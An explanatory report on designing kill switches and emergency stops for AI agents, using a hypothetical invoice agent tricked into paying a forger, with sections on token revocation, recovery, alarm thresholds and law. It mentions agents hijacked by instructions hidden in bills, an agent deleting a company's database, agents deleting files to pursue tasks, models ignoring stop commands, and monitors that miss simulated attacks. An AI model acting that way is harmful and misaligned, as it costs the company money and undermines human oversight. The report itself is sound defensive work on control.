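Clearing a stop should be harder than giving one, because a mistaken release can let the agent pay the forger, while a mistaken stop only delays some invoices. The company can give several employees keys that sign only stops, and require two named people to sign a release. The agent, its harness and the cloud platform should hold no key that can clear a stop. Someone at the site should reset a local switch by hand after checking with whoever pressed it. The reset should allow a restart but not trigger one, as ISO requires of machines.

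A stop caused by an expired lease can clear automatically, because nobody decided to stop the agent. When contact returns, the proxy should read the newest record first and renew the lease only if the state is still "running". Without this exception, staff would have to reset false stops by hand every few days.

### Why revoked credentials keep working

Revoking the agent's tokens may seem to make all this unnecessary, but many services go on accepting a revoked token until it expires.

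ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains why revoking a user's sessions in Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organisations, may not end access immediately. Each access token carries a signature and lists its own permissions and expiry time, so a service such as a mail server checks it without contacting Entra ID. Revocation cancels the refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, but an access token already issued ordinarily works until it expires, up to 90 minutes later. Services could check every token with the issuer on every call, but Microsoft considers this too resource-intensive.

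Microsoft uses *continuous access evaluation*, in which Entra ID notifies a service when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions. It builds on an open standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* by Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), which covers "human or robotic users". The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025. A companion profile is meant to help different companies' products work together, but the working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

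Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns that a notice may take up to 15 minutes. The security company ERNW measured the delay for four Microsoft services, but its figures are approximate because it ran each test only three times and checked every 10 seconds. The table shows how many calls the invoice company's forty copies could make during each delay if every call used a token of that kind.

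| What has to happen first | Delay | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint or Teams acts on a notice | Mostly 10–40 s in ERNW's tests | 200–800 |
| Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, acts on a notice | Often up to 5 min in ERNW's tests | 6,000 |
| Any supported service acts on a notice | Up to 15 min, according to Microsoft | 18,000 |
| An ordinary access token expires | 60–90 min | 72,000–108,000 |
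| A change of access policy or group membership takes effect | Up to a day, according to Microsoft | 1.7 million |

Few services receive these notices. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services, and only 33 supported the system. Even for those 33, the program has to request a token that the notices cover. Services outside Microsoft currently have no public way to join, so the invoice company's bank is unlikely to receive a notice from Entra ID.

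Coverage is narrower still for the accounts that software uses, which Microsoft calls workload identities. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says the notices work only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the common interface to the company's services. They don't cover managed identities, accounts whose credentials the cloud platform manages, which programs in Microsoft's cloud often use. If an agent is covered, an administrator can revoke its access by marking its account as compromised. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) notes that this works only if the agent's token has the right marker. It recommends a policy that also blocks compromised accounts, so that nobody can sign in to the application again.

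Tokens still expire when the cloud is unreachable. If Entra ID is down, staff can't revoke anything, but the agent can't get new tokens either, so it loses access when its current token expires, ordinarily 60 to 90 minutes after issue. Continuous access evaluation can prolong that access, because Microsoft lets the tokens it covers last up to 28 hours, expecting a notice to end them sooner. Only seven of the 33 services ERNW identified issued such long tokens. A setting that limits how long users can go without signing in again shortens those tokens to 60 to 90 minutes.

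Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes as a general remedy but gave them up because they made its services less reliable. They may suit agents better than people, since a program can renew a token every five minutes without interrupting anyone's work. But like leases, they would stop agents by mistake whenever the login system was down.

ERNW found one control that worked with no measurable delay: if a policy allowed a token only from certain network addresses, all four services refused it from anywhere else. Each service can check where a request comes from, so it doesn't have to wait for a notice. The invoice company could have each service accept the agent's tokens only from the addresses of the company's three edges. Once the edges had closed, a token would be useless outside them, even if nobody could reach Entra ID to revoke it. It would still work for a program on a staff computer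 behind the same edge, which is another reason to give the agent its own outside address.

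## What continues after the traffic is cut, and how does work resume?

Once the invoice company's three edges are closed, none of the forty copies can reach the bank, the mail host or the model. The actions they took before the cut are not undone, and some are still in progress. Gulf News warns that people may take a quiet dashboard to mean the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The table lists what the company's staff would have to look for.

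| What the cut leaves | Example at the invoice company | Who can stop or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted payments | Bills paid since 2 p.m., and the run booked for six o'clock | The bank |
| Sent mail | A message telling a supplier that its bill is approved | Nobody can reliably recall it, but staff can send a correction |
| Jobs queued at other services | An export of supplier records that the accounts system will email at five | The accounts system's administrator |
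| Sub-agents elsewhere | One that chases a missing purchase order from a vendor's servers | The vendor |
| Scheduled tasks | A timer that starts a new copy every morning | Whoever manages the machine or platform that holds the timer |
| Changed records and local files | New bank details for a supplier | Staff, from a backup or the record's history |

Changed records can do harm for the longest after traffic is cut. If a copy of the agent replaced a supplier's account number with a forger's, an employee who pays next month's bill by hand will also pay the forger. The harness can still change local files, so staff should suspend its process soon after the cut.

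### One payment in four states

If one copy of the agent is paying a forged bill when its traffic is cut, the staff's options depend on how far the payment has gone.

If the copy has not sent the payment, no money has moved, and the payment exists only in the harness's queue or in the model's last reply. Staff should delete it, or a restarted copy may send it.

If the copy has sent a payment request without receiving a reply, the bank may have accepted the payment or may never have received the request. The company can't tell which from its own records, so staff have to ask the bank before resending the payment. Few payments will be in this state. If other systems take half a second to answer, copies that together make 20 calls a second will have about ten calls awaiting a reply when the traffic is cut. If one call in ten is a payment, about one payment will be in doubt. Staff can find it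 by searching the harness's log for a payment call with no result.

A *pending* payment is one the bank has accepted but not yet executed, like the six o'clock run. The staff have almost four hours to cancel that run by telephone or on the bank's website.

Once a payment *settles*, the money is in the other account. The company can ask its bank to request a return, but a forger has probably moved the money on by then. If a copy of the agent paid a genuine supplier twice, the supplier can refund the second payment or set it against the next bill.

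### What agents do after a lost reply

When an agent sends a payment and gets no reply, the obvious next step is to send it again, which risks paying twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this causes duplicates. It gave agents tasks in mock business systems, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. Each agent did each task twice under the same settings, once undisturbed and once with a fault. In the main test, the server carried out the action but its confirmation never reached the agent. A network cut has the same effect, except that a stopped agent can't try again until somebody restarts it.

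The simplest harness in the study repeated a failed call up to three times. With two small Llama models, this duplicated an action in 53% of runs. Newer commercial models did no better on the same tasks, with duplicates in 66% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2. On tasks that the models had completed without interruption, each recovered correctly about a fifth of the time.

The outcome depended heavily on when the fault occurred. Sah and colleagues compared faults at three points in four multi-step tasks, using the two commercial models. The percentages again include only runs in which the model had completed the task without a fault.

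| What the harness did after the fault | Recovered, fault before any change | Recovered, fault halfway through | Recovered, change made but reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Tried again with a unique request identifier | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Checked what had happened, then tried again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

When a task was interrupted halfway through a change, even checking first rescued only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment whose first half was visible from outside. On another task, a leftover lock file blocked the repair. The results come from mock systems with a single fault per run, and Sah and colleagues added the checking method after their main study, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real bank. But half-finished changes, which an abrupt cut can leave behind, were the hardest case for every method.

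### Preparing work for an abrupt stop

An *idempotency key* is a unique identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request. The harness attaches the key to the payment request, and the bank stores it with the result. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the first result without moving money again.

For this to work, the bank's server has to recognise the identifier. Only three of the twelve servers in UndoBench's main test recognised identifiers. On those three, the Llama agents recovered every time and duplicated nothing. When Sah and colleagues added this support to all twelve servers, the commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates.

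The identifier must also stay the same after a restart. UndoBench's harness computed it from the task, the tool and the details of the call. A language model may word a payment reference differently the second time, which would produce a new identifier and a second payment. The invoice company should derive the identifier from the supplier and the bill number, which don't change. This also gives two genuine bills for the same amount different identifiers.

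A *short hold* before an irreversible step is simpler still. Suppose the agent can't send payments straight to the bank, and each one waits ten minutes in a separate program. The company's slow human trigger takes 52 seconds, so when the edges close at about 2:01, every forged payment since 2 p.m. is still waiting and staff can delete it. Few suppliers would notice the wait. The stop order must also freeze the waiting payments, or the program will start sending them at 2:10. A hold helps only if it lasts longer than the stop time, so a ten-minute hold wouldn't have helped against a delay of days like OpenAI's in July.

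A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's state from which it can resume. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and working environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. Restoring only one of them could leave the agent's context inconsistent with its files. Restoring a checkpoint on the company's machines does not reverse payments at the bank. If staff restore a copy of the agent from 1:55 p.m., it has no record of the bills it paid at 1:58 and may pay them again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers testing checkpoints in five agent frameworks demonstrated a double payment and unauthorised mail forwarding. One proposed remedy is a log of outside effects that the harness checks after a restore, though someone must first identify which actions are irreversible.

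A *compensating action* offsets a completed step that can't be erased, as a refund offsets a payment. Database engineers call a series of steps with compensating actions a *saga*. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. The order matters because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

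This method needs changes before it suits an emergency stop. The procedure in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) retries a step after a temporary error, then asks the model for an alternative, and starts undoing actions only if these fail. That makes sense when a server is briefly unavailable, but after a stop for fraud, the model might find another way to pay the forger. The compensating actions also need network access, which the agent has just lost, so a separate program with its own credentials must run them, or staff must do them by hand. Some of these actions, such as requesting a refund from the forger, will fail anyway.

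*Atomix* (2026) tests a software layer that combines retries, compensation and duplicate protection. With a fault rate of 0.30, agents using it finished 57% of simulated retail tasks without leaving duplicate or incomplete actions. Most of the alternatives, including a plain saga, did so on 0% to 7% of tasks. The lead is large even with only 30 tasks per setting, but agents using the layer still failed to finish 43% of tasks cleanly.

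Measurements like these are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, found only 27 entries that covered rollback among the 435 it reviewed, and none that measured recovery. It recommends borrowing two targets from database engineering. A *recovery point* sets how much recent work an operator can tolerate losing, and a *recovery time* sets how soon work must resume. The invoice company could accept losing an hour of half-read bills but no payment records, and aim to resume the next morning.

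### When an immediate cut does more harm

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three ways to stop a machine. In the usual summary, a category 0 stop immediately removes power from the moving parts. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest, then removes the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, whichever is safer. A heavy spinning drum, for example, may come to rest sooner with a category 1 stop, because the motor can brake it.

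A network cut resembles category 0. Asking the agent to wrap up and cutting it off after a fixed number of seconds resembles category 1, and a pause that leaves its access in place resembles category 2. The comparison fails when the agent controls equipment. Cutting power to a saw removes the energy that makes it dangerous, but cutting off an agent that sets a chemical reactor's temperature removes only the control, and the heater stays at its last setting. Like the drone whose lease runs out, the reactor needs a safe state and a local controller to bring it there.

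In a hospital, an agent changing a patient's prescription might cancel the old dose and then enter the new one. If the kill switch cuts the agent's traffic between the two steps, the patient has no prescription. The better remedy is to make the change a single step that either happens completely or not at all. Where that is impossible, waiting a few seconds before cutting the traffic would be safer than cutting it immediately, unless the new dose is itself the error.

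The same problem arises when an agent spends minutes or hours moving a company's records to a new database. According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* (Finnish for "An AI agent's kill switch is only a last resort"), the security company Check Point warns that stopping an agent can leave a migration or a customer's request unfinished, and that users may work around safeguards that interrupt them too readily. Check Point prefers to block only the dangerous action and offer the agent a safe alternative. In its own laboratory experiments, this stopped attacks about as well as plain blocking, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did with no safeguards. Check Point sells security products, and ETN notes that the experiments didn't test a commercial one.

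An operator can also let one operation finish while stopping the rest. For example, the edge could keep the migration's database connection open for up to five minutes and close every other connection immediately. Engineers would have to mark the operation and set its time limit beforehand. The person giving the stop order should be able to cancel this exception, because the migration itself might be deleting customers' data and could continue doing so for another five minutes.

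The scope of the cut matters as well as its timing. In a November 2026 publication for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise and colleagues warn that the broader a kill switch's effect, the more "collateral damage or disruption" it may cause. They advise looking for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, and finding out who controls it and how to check that it worked. They accept that a broader cut may be necessary if an agent has escaped its environment unnoticed.

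At the invoice company, the narrow cut is to block the agent's own address range. The company should decide on this in advance, because the agent can make another 200 tool calls for every ten seconds staff spend looking for the narrowest cut. If an incident doesn't fit the plan, the company can cut off all its agents and reconnect the healthy ones as it clears them.

Disruption can also come from outside the company. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that workflows could be disrupted overnight if a model they depend on suddenly became unavailable. The invoice company therefore needs a way to pay urgent bills by hand, whether or not it stopped the agent itself.

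### Restarting the agent

In October 2026, the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives voluntary advice on incidents with highly capable agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the agencies' advice on evidence and restarting, which suits the invoice company with some changes.

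The staff should preserve evidence before they repair anything. Restarting a machine erases whatever the agent held in memory, so they should first suspend the process and copy its memory and files. The agencies recommend preserving the model's weights and keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that include tool calls the controls rejected. A company that rents its model can't preserve the weights, but it can record the exact model version and ask the provider to keep its own logs. If staff use an AI model to help read the logs, the agencies advise cross-checking its output with a model from a different family and having people verify the key facts.

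Next, the company replaces every credential the agent could read, because a copy of the agent may have sent one elsewhere without using it. Staff should keep watching the receiving systems until the revoked tokens have expired.

To reconcile the records, staff compare the harness's log, the company's ledger and the bank's statement, payment by payment. A payment that is in the log but not on the statement may never have reached the bank. One that is on the statement but not in the ledger may be a duplicate or a forgery. Staff also have to check supplier details that changed before the cut, and any work still scheduled. If they paid bills by hand during the outage, they should record each one under the identifier the agent would have used, or the restarted agent may pay it again.

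Then they look for the cause. The agencies distinguish between an agent that strays from its task on its own and one that an attacker directed, for instance through instructions hidden in a document. If the forged bills contained such instructions, the company needs a payee check that the agent can't override. If the agent invented the payees, the fault may lie in its instructions or in the model. The agencies suggest replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. The company can do this with the forged bills and a mock bank, but a few replays prove little because a model's behaviour varies between runs. If the repaired agent would still pay the forger one time in twenty, there is about a 60% chance that ten replays would include no such payment, and about a 5% chance that sixty would include none.

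The agencies recommend that, before the agent restarts, staff rebuild it from verified copies of the software and settings, then test the monitors, allowlists, permissions and shutdown mechanism. Somebody should also record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. The forged bills may still be in the mailbox, so staff have to remove them before any copy of the agent reads its mail.

The company could first run one copy that reads bills and proposes payments but can't make them. If its proposals match the staff's decisions for a day, it can start paying, with a person approving each payment. The other thirty-nine can follow in groups rather than all at once, despite the backlog of overdue bills. Payment limits should stay low until the backlog is gone, because a forged bill is easiest to miss when hundreds of genuine ones are waiting.

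## Who should be able to stop an agent, and when should it happen automatically?

If the invoice company stops its agent because of a false alarm, staff still have to reconcile the records, and suppliers wait longer for their money. If it ignores a real alarm, the forger keeps getting paid. The company can use a simple rule to compare the harm from these two mistakes.

Let p be the probability, given what staff know, that the agent is doing harm. Let H be the harm that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping costs (1 − p) × C on average, because the company loses C only if the agent was healthy. Letting the agent run costs p × H on average. Stopping is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

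stop when p > C / (C + H)

H includes only harm that hasn't happened yet. Once the coding agent had deleted PocketOS's database, H was close to zero, because stopping the agent could no longer save anything. C can include more than money, such as the risk to hospital patients whose prescriptions depend on the agent.

### What one alarm justifies

Suppose one in 10,000 of the invoice agent's sessions is harmful and would cost the company $1,000,000 if nobody stopped it. A detector flags 99% of harmful sessions and 1% of healthy ones. In a million sessions, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 healthy ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so a flagged session has a 0.98% chance of being harmful.

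Whether that chance justifies a stop depends on how much the company stops.

| What the company stops | Cost if needless | Threshold for p | Does one alarm (0.98%) justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | $1,000 | 0.10% | Yes, easily |
| The invoice agent, all forty copies | $10,000 | 0.99% | Almost exactly break-even |
| The fleet, meaning every agent the company runs | $100,000 | 9.1% | No |

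Over the million sessions, stopping every flagged session would cost about $10 million and prevent $99 million in losses. Stopping the whole fleet at each alarm would prevent the same losses but cost about $1 billion, so if the company's only switch stopped everything, staff would be right to ignore almost every alarm. This difference in cost is the main argument for graded scopes.

The table covers only harm confined to one session. If all forty copies share a faulty instruction, a wider stop prevents more harm, so H is larger. One alarm would justify stopping the fleet if that prevented more than about $10 million in losses.

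Real detectors may do worse than the one in the example. *AIRGuard* (2026) tests a guard that checks an agent's tool calls before they take effect. The guard cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 22% to 4%, whereas putting the same policy in the agent's prompt cut it only to 17%. It also had a 6% rate of "overdefense", or blocking legitimate activity. If the invoice company's detector had a 6% false-alarm rate, an alarm would mean only a 0.16% chance of harm. Automatic session stops would still be worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin.

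AI agents also trigger detection rules designed to catch intruders, as the security company Sophos found when it examined a week of records from its Windows software in June. An agent can look like an attacker when it installs software or tries another route after a failure. Sophos presents this as evidence that its protections work as designed, which may be true, but customers still have to deal with the alarms.

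Detectors also miss attacks. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring, the system missed half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. If the invoice company's detector caught only half of harmful sessions, stopping flagged sessions would still be worthwhile, but the other half would trigger no alarm.

### When to wait for a person

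Having a person check an alarm before stopping a session can prevent a needless stop, but the harm may continue during the check. Suppose the $1,000,000 loss builds up evenly over an hour. Since an alarm has a 0.98% chance of being real, each minute of waiting costs the company $163 on average. Stopping the session immediately costs about $990 on average, because the alarm is probably false. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if the person can determine whether the alarm is real within about six minutes.

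Stopping the whole invoice agent immediately on one alarm costs $9,900 on average, so even a half-hour review, at about $4,900, is better. But if the entire loss could happen in a single call, as it did at PocketOS, any wait may be too long, and the only sensible choices are an immediate stop or a control that blocks the call.

The company should therefore let software stop single sessions and leave most wider stops to people. TechTarget recommends a similar division, with a manual button for faults that the automatic circuit breakers miss.

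Some products follow this division only in part. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that can automatically stop a single conversation. The service reviews the agent's actions asynchronously, so an action may finish before the service stops the conversation. OpenAI warns that a flag does not prove the agent disobeyed its instructions and advises developers to require human approval for consequential actions. TechRadar mentions a Trust3 AI product that can automatically stop an agent when the agent's security score falls below a set threshold. In contrast, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* says nothing goes into quarantine without human review.

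MuleSoft's default settings make that review less reliable. After one alert, the software waits an hour before sending another about the same agent, problem and verdict. If the employee on duty misses the alert, the flag stays in the review queue, but a single copy of the invoice agent could make 1,800 more calls before the next alert. An operator can shorten the wait to a minute, but that means more alerts to read.

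People also get worse at responding to alarms that are usually false. In the invoice example, staff would see about a hundred false alarms for each real one. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon's Eric Brandwine compares this to a new emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm at first but becomes less diligent after weeks of false ones. Stopping sessions automatically helps because the session is already idle when the employee reads the alarm.

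Software can stop more than a single session if it has better evidence. If a second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors also raised an alarm, the estimated chance of harm would rise from about 1% to about 50%, far above the threshold for stopping the fleet. OpenAI monitors its own models in stages. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity run on every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

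It is hard to make two detectors independent. If an unfamiliar supplier name confuses both, the second alarm adds almost no information. For the invoice agent, a better second check would compare the payee's bank account with the approved list, without using a language model. Several payments to the same unapproved account within two seconds could justify stopping all forty copies automatically, which would take the 4.1 seconds calculated earlier.

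OpenAI expects to automate wider stops eventually, but for now people make the decision. According to The Next Web (2026), the company told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, and that its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. Whether full automation would be an improvement depends mainly on the rate of false alarms, which OpenAI hasn't published.

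### Who may order what

The invoice company should write down who can stop what before an incident. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should press the button when an agent comes as part of purchased software. The company has to settle that in the contract, because it may have no switch of its own. For the agents it runs itself, it could use these rules:

| Scope | Who may order the stop | What they need to know | Who may release it |
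|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Software, or any employee who handles bills | One alarm | The employee on duty, after reading the log |
| The invoice agent, all forty copies | The employee on duty, or software with two independent alarms | The fault may affect other copies | Two named people |
| Every agent the company runs | Any one of three named officers | Several agents are doing harm, or nobody can tell which one is | Two of the officers |

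The local button described earlier is an exception, since anyone in the office may press it. It stops only the agents at that site.

The employee on duty must be able to stop an agent without asking a manager. Otherwise the agent keeps running while the employee looks for one. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for a needless stop made in good faith. A needless stop costs the company $10,000, but an employee who fears being fired for one will wait for much stronger evidence than the rule requires.

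Requiring two people to approve a fleet stop would prevent some mistakes, but it would also make the switch less dependable. Suppose each officer independently has a 90% chance of answering the phone within five minutes. If two officers must both approve, the company has an 81% chance of reaching them in time. If either can give the order alone, the chance of reaching at least one is 99%, and adding a third officer who can also act alone raises it to 99.9%.

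A second officer can still review the stop afterwards. If it was a mistake, the two officers lift it together, and the company has lost perhaps half an hour of work. Requiring two people to approve a stop beforehand makes sense only where an abrupt stop could cause serious harm, for example where an agent helps run a hospital.

Commercial products don't necessarily separate these rights. MuleSoft's documentation lists one set of permissions for setting up the controls, quarantining an agent and restoring its access. A customer who wants some employees to be able to stop agents but not restart them should check whether the product allows this.

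### Using the switch as a weapon

Anyone who can give a stop order can halt the company's work. An extortionist who stole an officer's key could stop every agent on payday, and so could a disgruntled employee who already has access. Signed orders limit who can do this, and logs discourage employees from trying. CrowdStrike says its product records every action, and MuleSoft's audit log includes the user's name and the time.

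An automatic trigger is easier to abuse than a manual one, because an attacker needs no key. If one suspicious bill stopped the whole fleet, anyone could do $100,000 of damage by emailing one. If it stops only the session that reads it, the attacker has to send a hundred bills to do the same damage, and the company can block the sender after the first few.

An attacker may also stop the agent so that staff have to pay urgent bills by hand, often in a hurry and perhaps without the usual check of the payee. A forger could trigger a stop and then telephone about an overdue payment. The company should apply the same payee check to manual payments.

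Attackers could also send harmless bills that set off alarms for weeks, so that staff start ignoring the alarms or raise the threshold. Staff should investigate a sudden increase in false alarms before changing the threshold.

Somebody may also prevent a justified stop. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on paying bills on time may press the employee on duty to let the agent run. The log should therefore record every decision to stop an agent or dismiss an alarm, with the reason. OpenAI's July timeline is useful largely because it includes a decision not to stop.

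### The precedent in financial trading

Trading firms had to solve much of this problem long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against Knight, the firm's technicians had installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old trading function. The new orders switched it on, and it sent millions of orders into the market.

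Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too. Each additional minute cost about $10 million, so a firm in that position should cut off the orders before looking for the cause.

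The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, before the accident. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them. The rule therefore puts limits ahead of emergency stops. Knight's controls did not meet its requirements.

In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, at any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must either have access to the switch or be able at all times to contact someone who does. The regulation also requires real-time alerts within five seconds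 of the event that triggers them.

Operators of agents could adopt most of this. They too need preset limits, a stop that works at several scopes, a reliable way to trace each action to the agent responsible, and someone who can always be reached. Cancelling orders, like cutting an agent's traffic, doesn't undo what has already happened. Knight's completed trades left it holding billions of dollars of shares it didn't want.

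The analogy with trading fails mainly because problems are harder to detect with an agent. A trading firm can measure its exposure in money at every moment and compare it with a limit. An agent that deletes files, sends emails and changes records has no such single measure, and a payment to a forger may look like a payment to a supplier. Trading venues also accept a standard message that cancels an order, whereas an agent may use twenty services, each with its own way of cancelling an action or no way at all.

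### Switches against prevention

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, argues that companies will use more agents if they can stop them, and CrowdStrike presents human control of the switch as one of its main benefits. In the company's announcement, Rick Orloff, head of security at its customer Everpure, says the switch lets his team approve more agents. This is plausible, but it is evidence of customers' confidence rather than their safety. Kurtz also has a financial reason to encourage wider use of agents. The Indian Express quotes him calling safe agents "a massive market opportunity for CrowdStrike".

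Ariel Parnes of Mitiga accepts that brakes let a driver go faster but told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". Mitiga sells detection and investigation, so he too is recommending what his company sells. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If the invoice company's detector produced a tenth as many false alarms, an alarm would mean a 9.0% chance of harm instead of 1%. That would easily justify stopping all forty copies and nearly justify stopping the fleet. A faster switch would not help staff decide which alarms to believe.

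Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, would put prevention first. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort that nobody uses as their main protection. He wants developers to build systems that control outcomes "regardless of what's running inside them" and to test those controls under stress. He says an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. In TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026), he compares AI models to water that finds any crack in a basement wall.

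The threshold rule supports Garman's order of priorities. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and each harmful session loses $1,000,000, the expected loss is $100 a session. Any control that prevents the harm for less than $100 a session is worth running all the time, not only after an alarm. Checking each payee against an approved list costs far less than that.

But Garman's rule about permissions isn't enough by itself. A clerk at the invoice company may be allowed to pay any supplier, and forty copies of an agent with the clerk's permissions could pay a forger much faster than the clerk could. The agent needs narrower permissions and a limit on its payments. Garman also has a commercial interest here, since AWS sells the infrastructure companies would use to build these controls, and he published the post days before AWS's annual conference.

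Prevention also makes each alarm less likely to indicate real harm. If the payee check prevents nine out of ten harmful sessions, only one session in 100,000 is still harmful. A session that sets off the same detector then has a 0.099% chance of being harmful, just below the threshold for stopping even one session. The company is much safer, but it now needs a better detector to justify automatic stops. It still needs the switch, because the remaining harmful sessions may be those its other controls failed to anticipate, as OpenAI found in July.

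Check Point proposes different responses to two problems. According to ETN, it says that if an attacker has taken control of an agent, software should stop it immediately, because a person can't react quickly enough. Check Point considers it far more common for an agent to pursue its task too persistently, for instance by deleting files in its way. In that case, it would block only the dangerous action and offer a safe alternative, the method it tested in its laboratory. This reduces C, because the agent can keep working.

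The two cases are hard to tell apart in time. If a copy of the invoice agent tries to pay an unapproved account, hidden instructions in the bill may have hijacked it, or it may have believed a convincing forgery. The attempted payment looks the same either way. If the software offers a hijacked agent an alternative, the agent gets another chance to pay the forger. It would be safer to block the payment, pause the session and let an employee read the bill before the agent continues.

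## What do laws and proposed laws require?

In December 2026, the invoice company probably had no legal duty to install a kill switch for its agent. The European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to have one, and its AI Act will require a way to stop some other AI systems from December 2027 at the earliest. Most of the American measures are proposals, and they apply to companies that build large models rather than companies that deploy agents.

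### Binding rules in the European Union and China

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy. It doesn't include paying suppliers, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the invoice agent, though it probably would if the company used a similar agent to sort job applications.

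The main duty falls on the system's "provider", which in the Act means the company that puts the whole system on the market or into service under its own name. An operator that builds an agent on a rented model can therefore be the provider. A company that only uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary training and authority to supervise it, and must suspend its use if it seems to present a risk.

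Requiring a safe state is sensible because stopping an agent abruptly can leave a patient without a prescription. But Article 14 sets no time limit and doesn't explicitly require the stop to work when the model ignores it. A company could argue that a typed command is a "similar procedure", but that argument would be weak if the model ignores such commands in tests. To show compliance, the provider describes its oversight measures in the system's technical documentation. For most uses on the list, the provider assesses its own compliance.

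These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

China has had a narrower binding rule since August 2023. Its interim measures on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to stop generating and transmitting illegal content when they discover it. These companies must also warn, restrict or cut off customers who use the service for illegal activities. The rule doesn't cover agents that a company uses only internally.

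### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House on 23 July 2026. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which somebody would have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

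The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July. The introduced version may differ in details, though later press summaries give the same thresholds and penalties.

The bill would cover a company that runs a large AI system, offers it to others as an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at current American cloud prices. A model released in March would have earned nothing the year before, so a literal reading would exclude it until the following January unless its earlier versions count as the same technology. A model that took $120 million worth of computing power would no longer be covered if cloud prices fell by a fifth. The Department of Homeland Security could fix these gaps when it updates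 both definitions, which it would have to do every year.

Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to make rules requiring each covered company to maintain four capabilities. If the invoice agent's model came from such a company, they would have these effects:

| Required capability | Effect on the invoice agent | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | No copy gets another reply | Every user of the model |
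| Terminate users' access | The harnesses' requests fail | Everyone whose access the provider ends |
| Suspend a risky account, user or pattern of use | All forty copies lose the model if they share the account | Other agents on that account, or customers who use the model in a similar way |
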